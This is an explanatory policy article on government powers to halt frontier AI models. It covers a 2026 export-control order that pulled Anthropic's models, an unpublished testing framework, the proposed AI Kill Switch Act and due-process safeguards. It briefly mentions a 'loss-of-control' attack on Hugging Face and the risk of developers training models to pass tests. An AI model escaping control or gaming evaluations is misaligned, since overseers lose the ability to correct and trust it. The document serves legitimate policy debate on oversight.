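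On 12 June the Commerce Department invoked export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. American export law can treat sharing a controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and a company with a huge number of users cannot easily establish each one's nationality. So, as Bullock explains, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everybody. It took its two most advanced models off the market and restored them on 1 July.

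Bullock objects to how the government acted, but leaves open whether the decision was wise, since that depends on how serious a disputed vulnerability was. The government seemed to have been caught by surprise, relied on legal powers not designed for AI, and gave the company no due process. The company would also have had difficulty getting a quick court hearing, because the main export-control statute exempts decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of agency actions.

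The lack of a published standard also left the government's motives open to doubt. Trump had already punished Anthropic in February for refusing some military uses of Claude. There is no evidence that the June order was further punishment, but without stated criteria, outsiders could not check whether Commerce would have treated another company's model the same way.

The testing framework is still unpublished and has done little to reassure them. In early November The Information reported that officials were refusing to release information about it. The events of 12 June give developers a strong reason to volunteer for tests, however the order describes them. For this reason, an October analysis in Lawfare described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system.

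Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer could train its model to pass a published test, and details of a vulnerability could help attackers. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish which abilities would lead it to delay a release, how long it may take to decide, and who makes the decision.

### Limits on the power to stop a model

Two House members, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use those means after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE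 BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

This would improve on the June action in one respect, because Congress would have created the power for this purpose and said who holds it. But the criteria are still broad. Rozen reports that the bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. That describes the Hugging Face attack, but it could also describe an agent that deletes a customer's files by mistake. Stan describes the power as covering any system judged capable of "catastrophic harm". If capability alone were enough, an official might be able to shut down several leading models even when nothing had gone wrong. Requiring evidence of both a loss of control and an imminent, serious danger would leave much less room for abuse.

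Consultation is a weak safeguard, since the president appoints all three officials and can dismiss them. Stan says the catch in the bill is that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. The power would also not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not know about the attack until days after it began.

Deadlines like those in American aviation law would limit the damage from a mistaken order. The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend an airline's certificate immediately in an emergency, but the airline has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate body, to review whether the emergency is real. The board must answer within five days and decide the full appeal within 60. Under that timetable, Anthropic could have had a first ruling by 19 June, 12 days before its models returned. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders,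 by comparison, could last up to 45 days.

Lawmakers also have to decide whether a judge should review an order before or after it takes effect. Anthropic's draft bill would make the government go to court first. A federal judge can act within hours by issuing a temporary restraining order, which doesn't require hearing the other side and normally expires after 14 days. But a judge deciding that quickly would have to rely heavily on the government's account of a technical danger. If a model is already causing harm, it makes more sense to let officials act at once and have a court review the order within days. If a company is only planning a release, there is usually time for a hearing first.

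States would need similar limits. The Governor of California's recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and a governor can misuse such a power as easily as a president can. The law could also require either government to publish its reasons for a shutdown within 30 days, with dangerous details removed. Such a rule would have let outsiders judge whether the vulnerability behind the June order justified taking the models off the market for 19 days.
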